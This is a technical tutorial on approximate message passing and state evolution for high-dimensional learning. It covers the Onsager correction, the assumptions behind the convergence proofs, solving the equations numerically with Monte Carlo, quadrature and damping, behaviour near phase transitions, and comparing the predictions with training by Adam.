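```

Line 1 computes the student's output on each training input and subtracts $Vg_\mu$, using $g_\mu$ from the previous iteration. The result, $\omega_\mu$, estimates the output if example $\mu$ were missing from the training set. Line 2 applies the proximal map $\mathcal P_V$ to $\omega_\mu$ and computes the force $g_\mu$. Line 3 measures how quickly the forces weaken as the outputs move, which is the stiffness that the data add to the weights. Line 4 adds up the forces on each weight and includes a second correction, $\hat Vw$. Line 5 divides by the total stiffness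 of the penalty and the data, and line 6 updates the response.

Only lines 1 and 4 use the inputs, with one matrix-vector product each, so an iteration takes about as much computation as one gradient over the full dataset. Cui's version has a separate $V$ for each example and a separate $\hat V$ for each weight. With standard Gaussian inputs in high dimension, $V$ is nearly the same for every example and $\hat V$ for every weight, so one of each is enough.

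### The correction term

The previous update changed weight $i$ by $Vg_\mu x_{\mu i}/\sqrt d$ because of example $\mu$. Each such change is tiny, but it is proportional to the input component $x_{\mu i}$. When the student processes the same input again, the changes therefore add up instead of cancelling:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^d x_{\mu i}\cdot\frac{V g_\mu x_{\mu i}}{\sqrt d}=Vg_\mu\cdot\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_{\mu i}^2\approx Vg_\mu .$$

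This effect is of order one and is absent for a fresh input. Line 1 removes it, and the term $\hat Vw$ in line 4 removes the corresponding effect for the weights. A weight $w_i$ contributes to every output and so changes every force, and the changed forces act back on $w_i$ with a total of about $-\hat Vw_i$. Adding $\hat Vw_i$ cancels this reaction. Physicists call such corrections Onsager reaction terms, and they appeared in the theory of spin glasses long before AMP.

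The squared loss allows an exact illustration. Take a linear teacher with $\rho=1$, no label noise, $\alpha=2$ and $\lambda\to0$. With $r_\mu=y_\mu-\omega_\mu$, the six lines reduce to

$$r_\mu^t=y_\mu-\frac{x_\mu\cdot w^t}{\sqrt d}+\frac12\,r_\mu^{t-1},\qquad w^{t+1}=w^t+\frac{1}{2\sqrt d}\sum_\mu r_\mu^t\,x_\mu .$$

Without the term $\frac12r_\mu^{t-1}$, this is ordinary gradient descent with step size $\frac12$. After the first update, the average product of label and output is 1 on fresh inputs but 1.5 on the training inputs, because each example has contributed to its own output. The correction subtracts half of each label and restores the value to 1. Random-matrix theory gives the test errors for large $d$:

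| Updates | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.22 |

The uncorrected iteration diverges because gradient descent with step size $\frac12$ is stable only for curvatures below 4, and the largest curvature of this loss is $(1+\sqrt2)^2\approx5.8$. A smaller step would make gradient descent converge, but its errors would still not match the middle column.

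Donoho and colleagues found a similar contrast in compressed sensing. They ran AMP on signals of length 1,000 for 1,000 iterations, with 50 random problems at each setting. AMP's boundary between success and failure agreed with state evolution and with the known boundary for linear programming, a much slower method. Iterative thresholding, which is the same algorithm without the correction, succeeded only on sparser signals even after careful tuning, and state evolution failed to predict its errors from one iteration to the next.

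### Deriving state evolution

Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, motivate the recursion with a thought experiment in which a new dataset from the same teacher arrives at every iteration. The current weights are then independent of the inputs, so no correction is needed, and the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem give the statistics of the next step. AMP on a single dataset has the same statistics in high dimension because its correction cancels the dependence between weights and data. In the example above, gradient descent with step size $\frac12$ and fresh data at each step would also halve the error every time.

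The derivation for a student follows the variables through one iteration. It is heuristic, since it treats the terms in each sum as independent.

The response $V$ and the stiffness $\hat V$ are averages over many weights or examples, so they concentrate on fixed values. The corrected output $\omega_\mu$ is a sum of $d$ small contributions and becomes Gaussian. It has variance $q^t$ and covariance $m^t$ with the teacher's output on the same input. The two outputs have the same joint distribution as they would on a fresh input, even though $x_\mu$ is in the training set.

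The vector $b$ is less straightforward, because the labels depend on the inputs through the teacher. The teacher's output on example $\mu$ contains the small term $x_{\mu i}w_{\star i}/\sqrt d$, which shifts the force $g_\mu$ slightly in proportion to $w_{\star i}$. Over all $n$ examples, these shifts add up to a systematic pull $\hat m^tw_{\star i}$. The rest of the sum is Gaussian noise, whose variance $\hat q^t$ is $\alpha$ times the mean squared force. Hence

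$$b_i^t=\hat m^t\,w_{\star i}+\sqrt{\hat q^t}\,\xi_i,\qquad w_i^{t+1}=\frac{b_i^t}{\lambda+\hat V^t},$$

where $\xi_i$ is a standard Gaussian number. The order parameters for the next iteration then follow from the replica formulas with the current conjugates on the right-hand side, for example $m^{t+1}=\rho\,\hat m^t/(\lambda+\hat V^t)$. The conjugates are in turn the expectations from the replica calculation, evaluated at $m^t$, $q^t$ and $V^t$. The recursion is therefore the replica equations with time indices, as Cui shows for the whole family of narrow networks. Solving the equations by repeated substitution gives the same numbers as predicting an AMP run with the same starting values. In the example, $m^t=1$ from the first update on and $q^t=1+2^{-t}$, so the test error $1-2m^t+q^t$ is $2^{-t}$, as in the table.

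A variant of GAMP replaces the minimizations with averages over the posterior distribution and is designed to reach the Bayes-optimal error. Its state evolution tracks only one overlap, and *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* identifies the fixed points with the critical points of the replica free energy. If there are several fixed points, the algorithm can converge to one whose error is higher than the Bayes-optimal error.

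### Why a fixed point has zero gradient

Suppose that AMP has stopped changing. Line 2 then gives $\mathcal P_V(y_\mu,\omega_\mu)=\omega_\mu+Vg_\mu$, and by line 1 the right-hand side is $x_\mu\cdot w/\sqrt d$. The proximal map thus returns the student's actual output on the training input. For a differentiable loss, the definition of the proximal map implies that the force is minus the slope of the loss at this output:

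$$g_\mu=-\,\partial_z\ell\Big(y_\mu,\frac{x_\mu\cdot w}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

Lines 4 and 5 give $(\lambda+\hat V)w=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_\mu g_\mu x_\mu+\hat Vw$. The two terms with $\hat V$ cancel, leaving

$$\lambda w+\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{\mu=1}^n\partial_z\ell\Big(y_\mu,\frac{x_\mu\cdot w}{\sqrt d}\Big)\,x_\mu=0 .$$

The left-hand side is the gradient of the regularized training loss. Without the correction in line 1, the same algebra leads to a stationary point of a different objective, with the Moreau envelope in place of the loss. For squared loss, this objective is ridge regression with penalty $\lambda(1+V)$ instead of $\lambda$.

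None of these steps requires large $d$ or random data. *Fixed Points of Generalized Approximate Message Passing with Arbitrary Matrices* (2013) proves the corresponding result for any data matrix. It also shows that the algorithm's variance-like terms approximate the diagonal of the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). The average of this diagonal is the response $V$. The result does not guarantee that AMP converges, and AMP may fail to converge on strongly structured data.

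For a convex loss with $\lambda>0$, only one weight vector has zero gradient, so Adam, L-BFGS and AMP must all end there if each brings the gradient to zero. State evolution can then predict the test error of a student trained with Adam, even though it was derived for AMP.

State evolution shows that $m^t$ and $q^t$ converge, but the weights could keep moving while these overlaps stay constant, so a proof must also show that successive iterates approach each other. *Asymptotic Analysis of Nonlinear One-Bit Precoding in Massive MIMO Systems* (2025) gives a typical argument for a problem in wireless communication. It shows that the mean squared difference between successive iterates tends to zero as first the dimension and then the number of iterations goes to infinity. It then uses the optimality condition of the minimization problem to identify the limit.

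The overlap between the student's successive weight vectors has its own recursion. Once $m$, $q$ and $V$ have converged, and if successive iterates are close, each iteration multiplies the mean squared change per weight by $\alpha\,\mathbb E[(1-\partial_\omega\mathcal P_V)^2]$, the quantity in the replicon condition. If this factor is below 1, the weights converge. Otherwise they keep changing even though the order parameters are constant. In the example, $V$ tends to 1 and the derivative of the proximal map tends to $\frac12$, so the factor tends to $2\cdot\frac14=\frac12$.

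### What the link leaves open

A non-convex loss can have zero gradient at many weight vectors, so an AMP fixed point may be the global minimum, another local minimum or a saddle point. Cui notes that the additional solutions of the equations may describe critical points other than the global minimum. The free energy of each solution gives its training loss, so comparing free energies identifies the solution with the lowest loss, but Adam may stop at a different one.

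Every AMP fixed point has zero gradient, but a point with zero gradient need not be a fixed point that state evolution describes. To be one, its training output must be the global minimizer of the one-variable problem that defines the proximal map. This condition can fail when the loss is non-convex. Even if it holds, gradient descent may stop at weights whose overlaps match no solution of the state-evolution equations. Close agreement between theory and training in a non-convex problem is therefore an empirical finding. Cui's review includes two such comparisons, for an autoencoder and an attention layer trained with Adam at dimensions of 700 and 1,000.

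The starting point can also affect which fixed point AMP reaches. In the proof by Vilucchio and colleagues, AMP starts from a mixture that includes the teacher's weights and already satisfies the fixed-point equations, so the order parameters stay constant throughout the run. An ordinary run starts without the teacher's weights and may reach a different fixed point.

The index $t$ counts AMP iterations, not gradient-descent steps or training epochs. AMP uses the previous forces and sets its step size through $\hat V$, so AMP and gradient descent can take different paths to the same minimum. Predicting the result of a gradient-descent run that stops early requires other equations, which a later section covers. *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* describes these equations as similar to state evolution but more complex, and notes that AMP theorems can be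 used to derive them.

### What the proofs assume

Donoho and colleagues supported state evolution for their algorithm with heuristic arguments and simulations. Bayati and Montanari gave the first proof, building on a technique that Erwin Bolthausen had developed for spin glasses. The proof is difficult because the weights depend on the data matrix after one iteration. Bolthausen's idea was to consider what we know about the matrix from the iterations so far, instead of the distribution of the weights.

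The earlier iterations depend on the Gaussian matrix only through its products with a few known vectors, which are linear measurements of the matrix. Given these measurements, the matrix has the same distribution as its conditional mean plus an independent Gaussian matrix, projected so that it does not alter the measurements. The independent part produces new Gaussian noise at the next iteration. The conditional mean produces other terms, and the Onsager correction cancels the only non-Gaussian one that survives in high dimension. Induction over the iterations completes the argument.

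Bayati and Montanari assume independent Gaussian matrix entries with equal variance, a fixed ratio of measurements to unknowns, and bounded moments for the signal and the noise. The functions in the algorithm must act on each coordinate separately and be Lipschitz continuous. Under these conditions, averages over the coordinates converge to their state-evolution values with probability one, at any fixed iteration. The sign function has a jump, so the theorem does not cover it. *On the State Evolution of Approximate Message Passing with Discontinuous Denoisers* (2026) addresses such functions.

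Their main theorem covers linear measurements with independent noise. A teacher with a nonlinear output requires the more general theorem that Adel Javanmard and Montanari proved in 2013. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* cites this theorem as the proof of state evolution for GAMP. The theorem also allows independent Gaussian entries with unequal variances, but it still assumes Lipschitz functions and a fixed number of iterations.

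*Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (Montanari, 2026) surveys the extensions since then. Raphaël Berthier, Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen removed the restriction to functions that act on one coordinate at a time, which allows penalties that couple the weights. They still assume a Gaussian matrix and functions with a Lipschitz bound that holds uniformly in the dimension. Cédric Gerbelot and Berthier treat iterations with several random matrices, arranged as the edges of a graph with variables at its nodes. Their theorem covers many algorithms that previously needed separate proofs, including some for multi-layer models. Other results in the survey allow matrices with independent non-Gaussian entries, or rotationally invariant matrices if the correction coefficients change accordingly.

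For convex problems, message passing is directly connected to Gordon's inequality, the basis of the proof in the previous section. *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* (2026) starts from the simpler problem in that proof and recovers the fixed-point equations of both AMP and GAMP.

All these theorems fix the number of iterations while $d$ goes to infinity, but in an experiment $d$ is fixed and the algorithm runs until it converges. In 2018, Cynthia Rush and Ramji Venkataramanan narrowed this gap with finite-size error bounds for AMP in linear regression with Gaussian data. Their bounds cover a number of iterations of order $\log n/\log\log n$. Up to an unspecified constant factor, that is about 3.6 iterations for a thousand examples and 5.3 for a million. Montanari reports that later analyses reach $n^\delta$ iterations for some small positive $\delta$.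 Gen Li and Yuting Wei developed finite-size theories for low-rank signals in noise (2022) and for sparse and robust regression (2024), both cited in *State evolution beyond first-order methods I* (2025).

Away from phase transitions, fixing the number of iterations is not very restrictive. If the squared change in the weights halves at every iteration, twenty iterations reduce it by a factor of about a million, whatever the dimension. One can then choose the number of iterations for the desired accuracy before letting $d$ grow. Near a transition, the ratio between successive squared changes can approach 1, and the theory can require many more iterations and a much larger dimension to become accurate.

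## Solving the equations, with Monte Carlo where needed

To predict the test error, we first find a fixed point of the six equations for $m$, $q$, $V$ and their conjugates. For the squared loss, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. For most other losses, each iteration includes averages that have no closed form, so we compute them numerically, and any error in them carries over to the prediction.

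### Ridge regression by hand

Ridge regression is linear regression with an L2 penalty. Let the teacher have unit norm ($\rho=1$), let each label be $z_\star$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$, and let the loss be $\frac12(y-z)^2$. The force is then $g=(y-\omega)/(1+V)$, and the conjugates are

$$\hat m=\hat V=\frac{\alpha}{1+V},\qquad \hat q=\frac{\alpha\,(1+\Delta-2m+q)}{(1+V)^2}.$$

The bracketed term in $\hat q$ is the mean squared residual on a fresh noisy label, which is the test error $1-2m+q$ plus the label noise. The other three equations are as before, with $\rho=1$: $V=1/(\lambda+\hat V)$, $m=\hat m V$ and $q=(\hat m^2+\hat q)V^2$.

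With $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=\Delta=\frac12$, starting from $m=q=0$ and $V=1$, the first update gives $\hat m=\hat V=\frac12$, so $V=1/(\frac12+\frac12)=1$ again. $V$ is therefore already at its fixed point, and $m$ reaches $\frac12$ after one update and stays there. After that, only $q$ changes, according to $q\leftarrow\frac14+\frac14(\frac12+q)$.

| Iteration | $m$ | $q$ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
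| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each iteration divides the distance to the limit by four. The solution also gives the training error. Training divides every residual by $1+V=2$, so the mean squared residual is 0.25 on the training labels, compared with 1 on fresh noisy labels.

Ridge regression has an explicit minimizer, so random-matrix theory can check the result without replicas or message passing. Let $s_1,\dots,s_d$ be the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/d$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. Substituting the labels into the formula for the ridge weights and averaging over the noise and the teacher's direction gives a test error of

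$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\lambda^2+\Delta s_i}{(s_i+\lambda)^2}.$$

For $\Delta=\lambda$ this simplifies to $\lambda$ times the average of $1/(s_i+\lambda)$. In high dimension the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, so at $\alpha=1$ the average is $\frac12\big(\sqrt{1+4/\lambda}-1\big)$. The average equals 1 at $\lambda=\frac12$, so the test error is 0.5, as in the table. This average is also the response $V$, because $X^\top X/d+\lambda I$ is the Hessian of the training loss. For other noise levels with the same $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, both calculations give $(1+\Delta)/3$.

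If the teacher's weights are Gaussian, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda=\Delta$ computes the posterior mean and is Bayes-optimal, which is why $m$ and $q$ are equal.

### Sampling the averages

With the logistic loss, the proximal map has no formula and neither do the averages over it. A Monte Carlo estimate replaces each average by a mean over random draws. For a single-unit student and a twice differentiable loss, the whole calculation is:

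```
draw N pairs (ξ_i, η_i) of independent standard Gaussian numbers
choose starting values for m, q and V
repeat
   s ← sqrt(ρ − m²/q)
   for i = 1, ..., N
      ω_i  ← sqrt(q) ξ_i
      z*_i ← (m / sqrt(q)) ξ_i + s η_i
      y_i  ← label that the teacher assigns to z*_i
      p_i  ← minimizer over z of  ℓ(y_i, z) + (z − ω_i)² / (2V)
      g_i  ← (p_i − ω_i) / V
      h_i  ← ℓ''(y_i, p_i) / (1 + V ℓ''(y_i, p_i))
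   m̂ ← (α/s) · mean of η_i g_i
   q̂ ← α · mean of g_i²
   V̂ ← α · mean of h_i
   V' ← 1 / (λ + V̂)
   m' ← ρ m̂ V'
   q' ← (ρ m̂² + q̂) V'²
   move (m, q, V) towards (m', q', V')
until the values have settled
```

The lines for $\omega_i$ and $z_{\star i}$ draw pairs from the required joint distribution, with variances $q$ and $\rho$ and covariance $m$. If the labels are noisy, each draw also needs its own noise variable. The quantity $h_i$ is $-\partial_\omega g$, computed by differentiating the condition that defines the minimizer. This avoids finite differences, which would amplify the solver's errors. Because the code divides by $\sqrt q$, a run that starts "from zero" actually starts from a small positive $q$. After the run, averaging over the same kind of pairs gives the test error, without any proximal step.

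The proximal map is the global minimizer, but when the loss is non-convex, a local search may return a local minimum that is not the global one. If $V\ell''>-1$ everywhere, the quadratic term ensures that there is only one minimum. Otherwise it is safer to run the search from several starting points, such as $\omega_i$ and an output that fits the label, and keep the result with the lowest objective value.

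*Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) follows this procedure for classifiers, with $10^4$ to $10^5$ draws, and reports that the sampling fluctuations were negligible compared with the results of direct numerical experiments. In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) use at least $10^4$ draws for an attention layer whose rank grows with $d$. For each draw, they run a general-purpose minimizer from SciPy, starting very close to the output that reproduces the label. One iteration typically takes less than an hour on a laptop, but a learning curve needs many iterations at many values of $\alpha$. The whole project, including early exploration, took about 60,000 CPU hours.

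### Quadrature and the number of variables

Quadrature is usually better than sampling for one- or two-dimensional averages. It evaluates the integrand at chosen points with chosen weights, and for smooth functions its error falls much faster than random sampling's. Vilucchio and colleagues use SciPy's adaptive quadrature for their single-unit students and compute the proximal map with Brent's method, a one-dimensional search.

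A little algebra can reduce the dimension further. The equations in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* average over the label separately, using its probability given $\omega$. For a teacher that outputs a sign, this probability is a Gaussian distribution function,

$$P(y=1\mid\omega)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m\,\omega}{\sqrt{q\,(\rho q-m^2)}}\right).$$

A sum over two labels and a one-dimensional integral over $\omega$ remain. The paper comes with a public Python solver for several losses.

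With quadrature, the number of proximal problems to solve grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 20 points per variable requires 400 in two dimensions and 64 million in six. Cui identifies the integral over $L(K+M)$ Gaussian variables as the likely numerical bottleneck, and the two-token attention layer from the replica section has six such variables. One version of the layer that Catteau and colleagues study has two heads and ten tokens, and therefore 20 Gaussian noise variables, so the same grid would have about $10^{26}$ points.

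The error of a Monte Carlo mean is the standard deviation of the integrand divided by $\sqrt N$, whatever the number of variables. Extra variables can still increase that standard deviation, and they make each minimization slower, but they do not multiply the number of draws.

| Work | Gaussian averages | Proximal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vilucchio and colleagues | adaptive quadrature | one-dimensional search |
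| *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* | $10^4$ to $10^5$ draws | numerical for each draw, explicit for squared loss |
| Boncoraglio and colleagues | at least $10^4$ draws | numerical for each draw |
| Catteau and colleagues | Monte Carlo, number of draws not stated | numerical for each draw |

### How large the sampling error is

To see how accurate $10^4$ draws are in the ridge example, suppose we estimate the mean squared residual by sampling and keep the exact formulas for everything else. At the fixed point the residual is Gaussian with variance 1, so the mean of $N$ squared residuals has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/N}$, or 1.4 percent for $N=10^4$. After one update, the resulting error in $q$ is a quarter of this, about 0.0035.

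If the program reuses the same random draws at every step, the same error enters each time, and the contributions add up to $0.0035\times(1+\frac14+\frac1{16}+\dots)\approx0.005$. The iteration converges to machine precision, but to a value of $q$ that is off by this amount, which is one percent of the test error. With fresh draws at every step, $q$ keeps fluctuating around the right value with a standard deviation of about 0.004, and averaging it over 100 iterations reduces the error to about 0.0005. Reusing a million draws gives the same accuracy, and each iteration takes as much computation as 100 iterations with fresh draws.

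Reusing draws makes the update a deterministic function, so standard root-finding methods apply and the predicted error varies smoothly with $\lambda$. This smoothness helps when tuning $\lambda$, as Vilucchio and colleagues do with a one-dimensional search over converged solutions. However, a solution with ten stable digits is less accurate than it looks. Solving again with a different random seed shows the real uncertainty.

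Whether an error of 0.005 matters depends on the precision of the experiments. In the projection example from the first section, with half as many examples as dimensions, the test error at $d=1{,}000$ varied by about 0.02 between datasets, so the mean over 20 datasets has an uncertainty of 0.005. A theoretical curve from $10^4$ draws would be no more precise than that mean. A study that averages over more datasets, or looks for a small systematic offset at finite $d$, needs more draws.

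Two techniques can improve accuracy with less computation than adding draws. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) uses whitened samples, which are draws linearly transformed to have a mean of exactly zero and a covariance of exactly the identity. In the ridge example, this would remove the entire 1.4 percent error, since the mean of a squared residual depends only on the first two moments. With other losses, whitening removes only the part of the error that comes from those moments. The paper also keeps only the real part of its complex-valued integrand. In the exact average, each value pairs with its complex conjugate, so the imaginary parts cancel, but a finite sample almost never contains both members of a pair. Keeping only the real part imposes this cancellation, and the paper reports a large gain in stability.

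Another method is to compute part of the average exactly. In one version of the task that Catteau and colleagues study, the strengths of the hidden features vary from sequence to sequence as Gaussian variables. These strengths affect the proximal map only through $\omega$. Given $\omega$, their mean has a simple formula and can replace the random values, which never increases the variance of a single draw. In another version, one feature only flips its sign, so the average over the two signs is an exact sum and the rest is sampled.

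Some mathematically equal formulas behave very differently when their averages are estimated by sampling. Catteau and colleagues first write $\hat V$ as an average of the force times the Gaussian noise, multiplied by $q^{-1/2}$. If a single unit has $q=0.01$, this factor makes the sampling error ten times larger. If two heads have learned the same weights, the matrix $q$ has no inverse. Integration by parts turns the expression into an average of the derivative of the proximal map, which doesn't contain this factor. Catteau and colleagues use this form in the version with Gaussian features to stabilize the iteration. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* warns of the same problem with inverting $q$.

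### Damping and stopping

Nothing guarantees that repeated substitution converges. Near a fixed point, one update multiplies a small deviation by some factor $s$, the slope of the update. In the ridge example $s=\frac14$. If $s=-1.5$, the iterates overshoot the solution by more each time. Damping moves only part of the way to the new value,

$$x\leftarrow(1-\mu)\,x+\mu\,x_{\text{new}},$$

which changes the slope to $1-\mu(1-s)$. With $\mu=\frac12$, a slope of $-1.5$ becomes $-0.25$ and the iteration converges quickly. When the slope is already between 0 and 1, damping only slows convergence, in the ridge example from $\frac14$ to $\frac58$ per step. A slope above 1 stays above 1 for every positive $\mu$, so damping cannot hold the iteration at a solution from which deviations grow steadily in one direction.

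With several order parameters, $s$ becomes a matrix, and there are more choices of what to damp. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* uses separate step sizes for two groups of variables and reports that the iteration is most stable when one step size is 1 and the other is small. The iteration still occasionally fails at large $\alpha$, at low temperature and for strongly correlated teacher patterns, which leaves a few spurious jumps in the plotted curves. A jump in a computed curve is therefore not proof of a phase transition unless it persists when the step size and seed are changed.

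Damping coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because some papers multiply the new value by the coefficient and others multiply the old value. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the new value a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means no damping. In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024), the coefficient can be 0 but not 1, so 0 means no damping.

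Damping also averages out the noise from drawing new Monte Carlo samples at each iteration. In the ridge example with $\mu=0.1$, it reduces the fluctuations of $q$ from about 0.004 to 0.001, but the iteration converges much more slowly.

Most programs stop when the order parameters barely change. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), for example, stops when the relative change falls below $10^{-6}$. The remaining error can be much larger than the last change. If each step multiplies the error by $s$, the remaining error is $s/(1-s)$ times the last change. This factor is a third for $s=\frac14$ but 999 for $s=0.999$, where a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ leaves an error of about 0.1 percent. Heavy damping has the same effect because it brings $s$ close to 1. With fresh Monte Carlo draws at each iteration, the program may never reach a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. In the ridge example, successive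 values of $q$ keep differing by about 0.005. The program then has to average over a fixed number of iterations. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* sets both a tolerance and an iteration limit. It also keeps one of its variables above a small positive floor so that a bad step cannot make the one-dimensional problem degenerate.

### The slowdown near a phase transition

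At a continuous phase transition, where a new overlap starts to grow from zero, the slope reaches 1. A case with an explicit solution shows the effect. Catteau and colleagues compute a Bayes-optimal benchmark for their task, and for a single Gaussian feature of unit strength its equations combine into

$$q\leftarrow\frac{\alpha q}{1+(1+\alpha)q}.$$

The variable $q$ is the overlap between the hidden feature and a sample from its posterior distribution. For $\alpha\le1$ the only solution is $q=0$. For $\alpha>1$ there is a second solution, $q=(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+1)$, where the slope is $1/\alpha$. Starting from $q=10^{-6}$, the iteration comes within one percent of this solution after 25 steps at $\alpha=2$, but takes about 1,320 steps at $\alpha=1.01$. At $\alpha=1$, $q$ decays towards zero only as $1/(2t)$ after $t$ steps, so starting from $q=1$ it is still 0.0005 after a thousand steps.

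Sampling errors grow for the same reason. A constant error in the update shifts the fixed point by $1/(1-s)$ times that error, a factor of 2 at $\alpha=2$ and about 100 at $\alpha=1.01$. If these averages were estimated by sampling, $\alpha=1.01$ would need roughly 2,500 times as many draws as $\alpha=2$ for the same accuracy in $q$. A theoretical curve is therefore least reliable near the transition.

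Catteau and colleagues locate the transition using only the solution in which the heads have not yet learned a given feature. They add a small overlap with that feature and work out how one state-evolution step changes it. To first order, the step multiplies the overlap by a matrix that depends on $\alpha$, on the strength of the feature, and on an average over the derivative of the proximal map. The transition lies where the largest eigenvalue of this matrix equals 1. This calculation avoids the slow direction because it does not need a converged solution on the far side of the transition.

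### Choosing among several solutions

For a convex loss with $\lambda>0$, the equations have only one solution, and the solver will find it from any starting point if it converges. Running the solver from two very different starting points therefore tests the code. With a non-convex loss, the solution it finds can depend on the starting point.

An uninformed start has zero or nearly zero overlap with the teacher. It should be slightly asymmetric, because exact symmetry can trap the iteration. In the sign-flipping task described above, if the overlap with the flipping feature is exactly zero and the program uses the same noise draws for both signs, the two contributions to $\hat m$ cancel exactly. The overlap then stays at zero, even at values of $\alpha$ where a tiny perturbation would grow. A planted start begins close to the teacher, with $m$ and $q$ near $\rho$ for a single unit, or with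 different heads aligned to different features. It can find solutions that an uninformed start misses.

Catteau and colleagues begin with uninformed starts to learn which kinds of solution exist. Once they know a solution's structure, they follow it by using planted starts or by restricting the updates to solutions with that structure. For example, to follow the solution with two identical heads, a program can update one head and copy the result to the other. This keeps the iteration on the solution even where it is unstable, which damping cannot do, and provides the input for the eigenvalue calculation. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018) instead uses starting points meant to cover the basins of attraction of the typical fixed points.

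The solution at one value of $\alpha$ is a good initial guess for the next value. *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* uses this method for a model of associative memory. It starts at a parameter value where a solution with positive overlap is known, then changes the parameter in small steps, starting each iteration from the previous fixed point. At some value the solution stops being a fixed point of the iteration. Physicists call the line of such points in the parameter plane a spinodal. For a student, we can sweep $\alpha$ upwards from an uninformed solution and downwards from a planted one. If the two sweeps disagree over some interval, two solutions coexist there.

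Catteau et al. and Boncoraglio et al. both find the global minimum by selecting the solution with the lowest free energy $f$. The global minimum can change from one solution to the other well before the first disappears, so an iteration generally does not jump at the value of $\alpha$ where the two free energies cross.

Near the crossing, the difference in $f$ between the two solutions can be smaller than the sampling error of either value. Using the same draws for both solutions helps, because much of the error is then shared and cancels. It also helps to compute $f$ from the expression with the Moreau envelope, which is stationary at the fixed point, so a small error in the order parameters changes it only at second order. The equivalent sum of training loss and penalty is not stationary there. In the ridge example, an error of 0.005 in $q$ leaves the Moreau envelope expression unchanged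 at 0.25 but shifts the sum by about 0.002.

Selection by free energy compares only the solutions that the search has found. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* reports a solution with all order parameters equal to zero throughout the range of interest, and reports finding no others there. Failing to find other solutions makes their existence less likely but does not rule it out, and the same caution applies to a predicted global minimum when the loss is non-convex. If a training run ends below the lowest computed $f$ by more than finite-size effects and sampling error can explain, then either the search missed a solution or replica symmetry fails.

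## Designing a fair comparison with Adam

The state-evolution equations describe a minimizer of the regularized training loss in infinite dimension. A run with Adam gives one set of weights for one dataset at finite $d$, and those weights may not be close to a minimizer. To compare the two, we need to make sure Adam minimizes the same loss that the equations use, and we need a way to trace any mismatch to its cause.

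### Adam's update rule

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size. Let $G_t$ be the gradient of the training loss at the current weights. Adam keeps two running averages per weight, written here as $u$ and $s$ because $m$ and $V$ already denote order parameters:

$$u_t=\beta_1u_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,G_t,\qquad s_t=\beta_2s_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,G_t^2,$$

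$$w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\tilde u_t}{\sqrt{\tilde s_t}+\epsilon},\qquad \tilde u_t=\frac{u_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\quad \tilde s_t=\frac{s_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

All operations act on each weight separately. The default values are $\eta=0.001$, $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$. With these, $u$ averages roughly the last ten gradients, which smooths the update direction, and $s$ averages the squared gradient over roughly a thousand steps. Dividing by $\sqrt{\tilde s}$ puts the updates of weights with large and small gradients on the same scale. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them by dividing by $1-\beta^t$, using each average's own $\beta$. On the first step $u_1=0.1\,G_1$ and $s_1=0.001\,G_1^2$, so without the correction every weight would move by $3.2\,\eta$ instead of $\eta$. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

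Adam rarely moves a weight by more than about $\eta$ in one step, so a weight needs about a thousand steps to reach order one at the default learning rate. The loss here is a sum over examples plus the penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$, and the student's output is $w\cdot x/\sqrt d$. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, multiplying the whole loss by a constant does not change Adam's path, but multiplying only the sum or only the penalty does, which is easy to do by mistake. Code that averages over examples and leaves out the factor $1/\sqrt d$ needs an L2 coefficient of $\lambda/\alpha$ to solve the same problem.

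### When the optimizer does not matter

Suppose Adam uses the full dataset at every step with a constant $\eta$, and the weights converge. The gradient then converges to some $G$, Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square converge to $G$ and $G^2$, and each step approaches $-\eta\,G/(|G|+\epsilon)$. Because the weights converge, the steps must also shrink to zero, so $G=0$. Adam can therefore converge only to a point where the gradient of the regularized loss is zero. If there is only one such point, as for a convex loss with $\lambda>0$, a convergent run must end at the minimizer that the theory describes.

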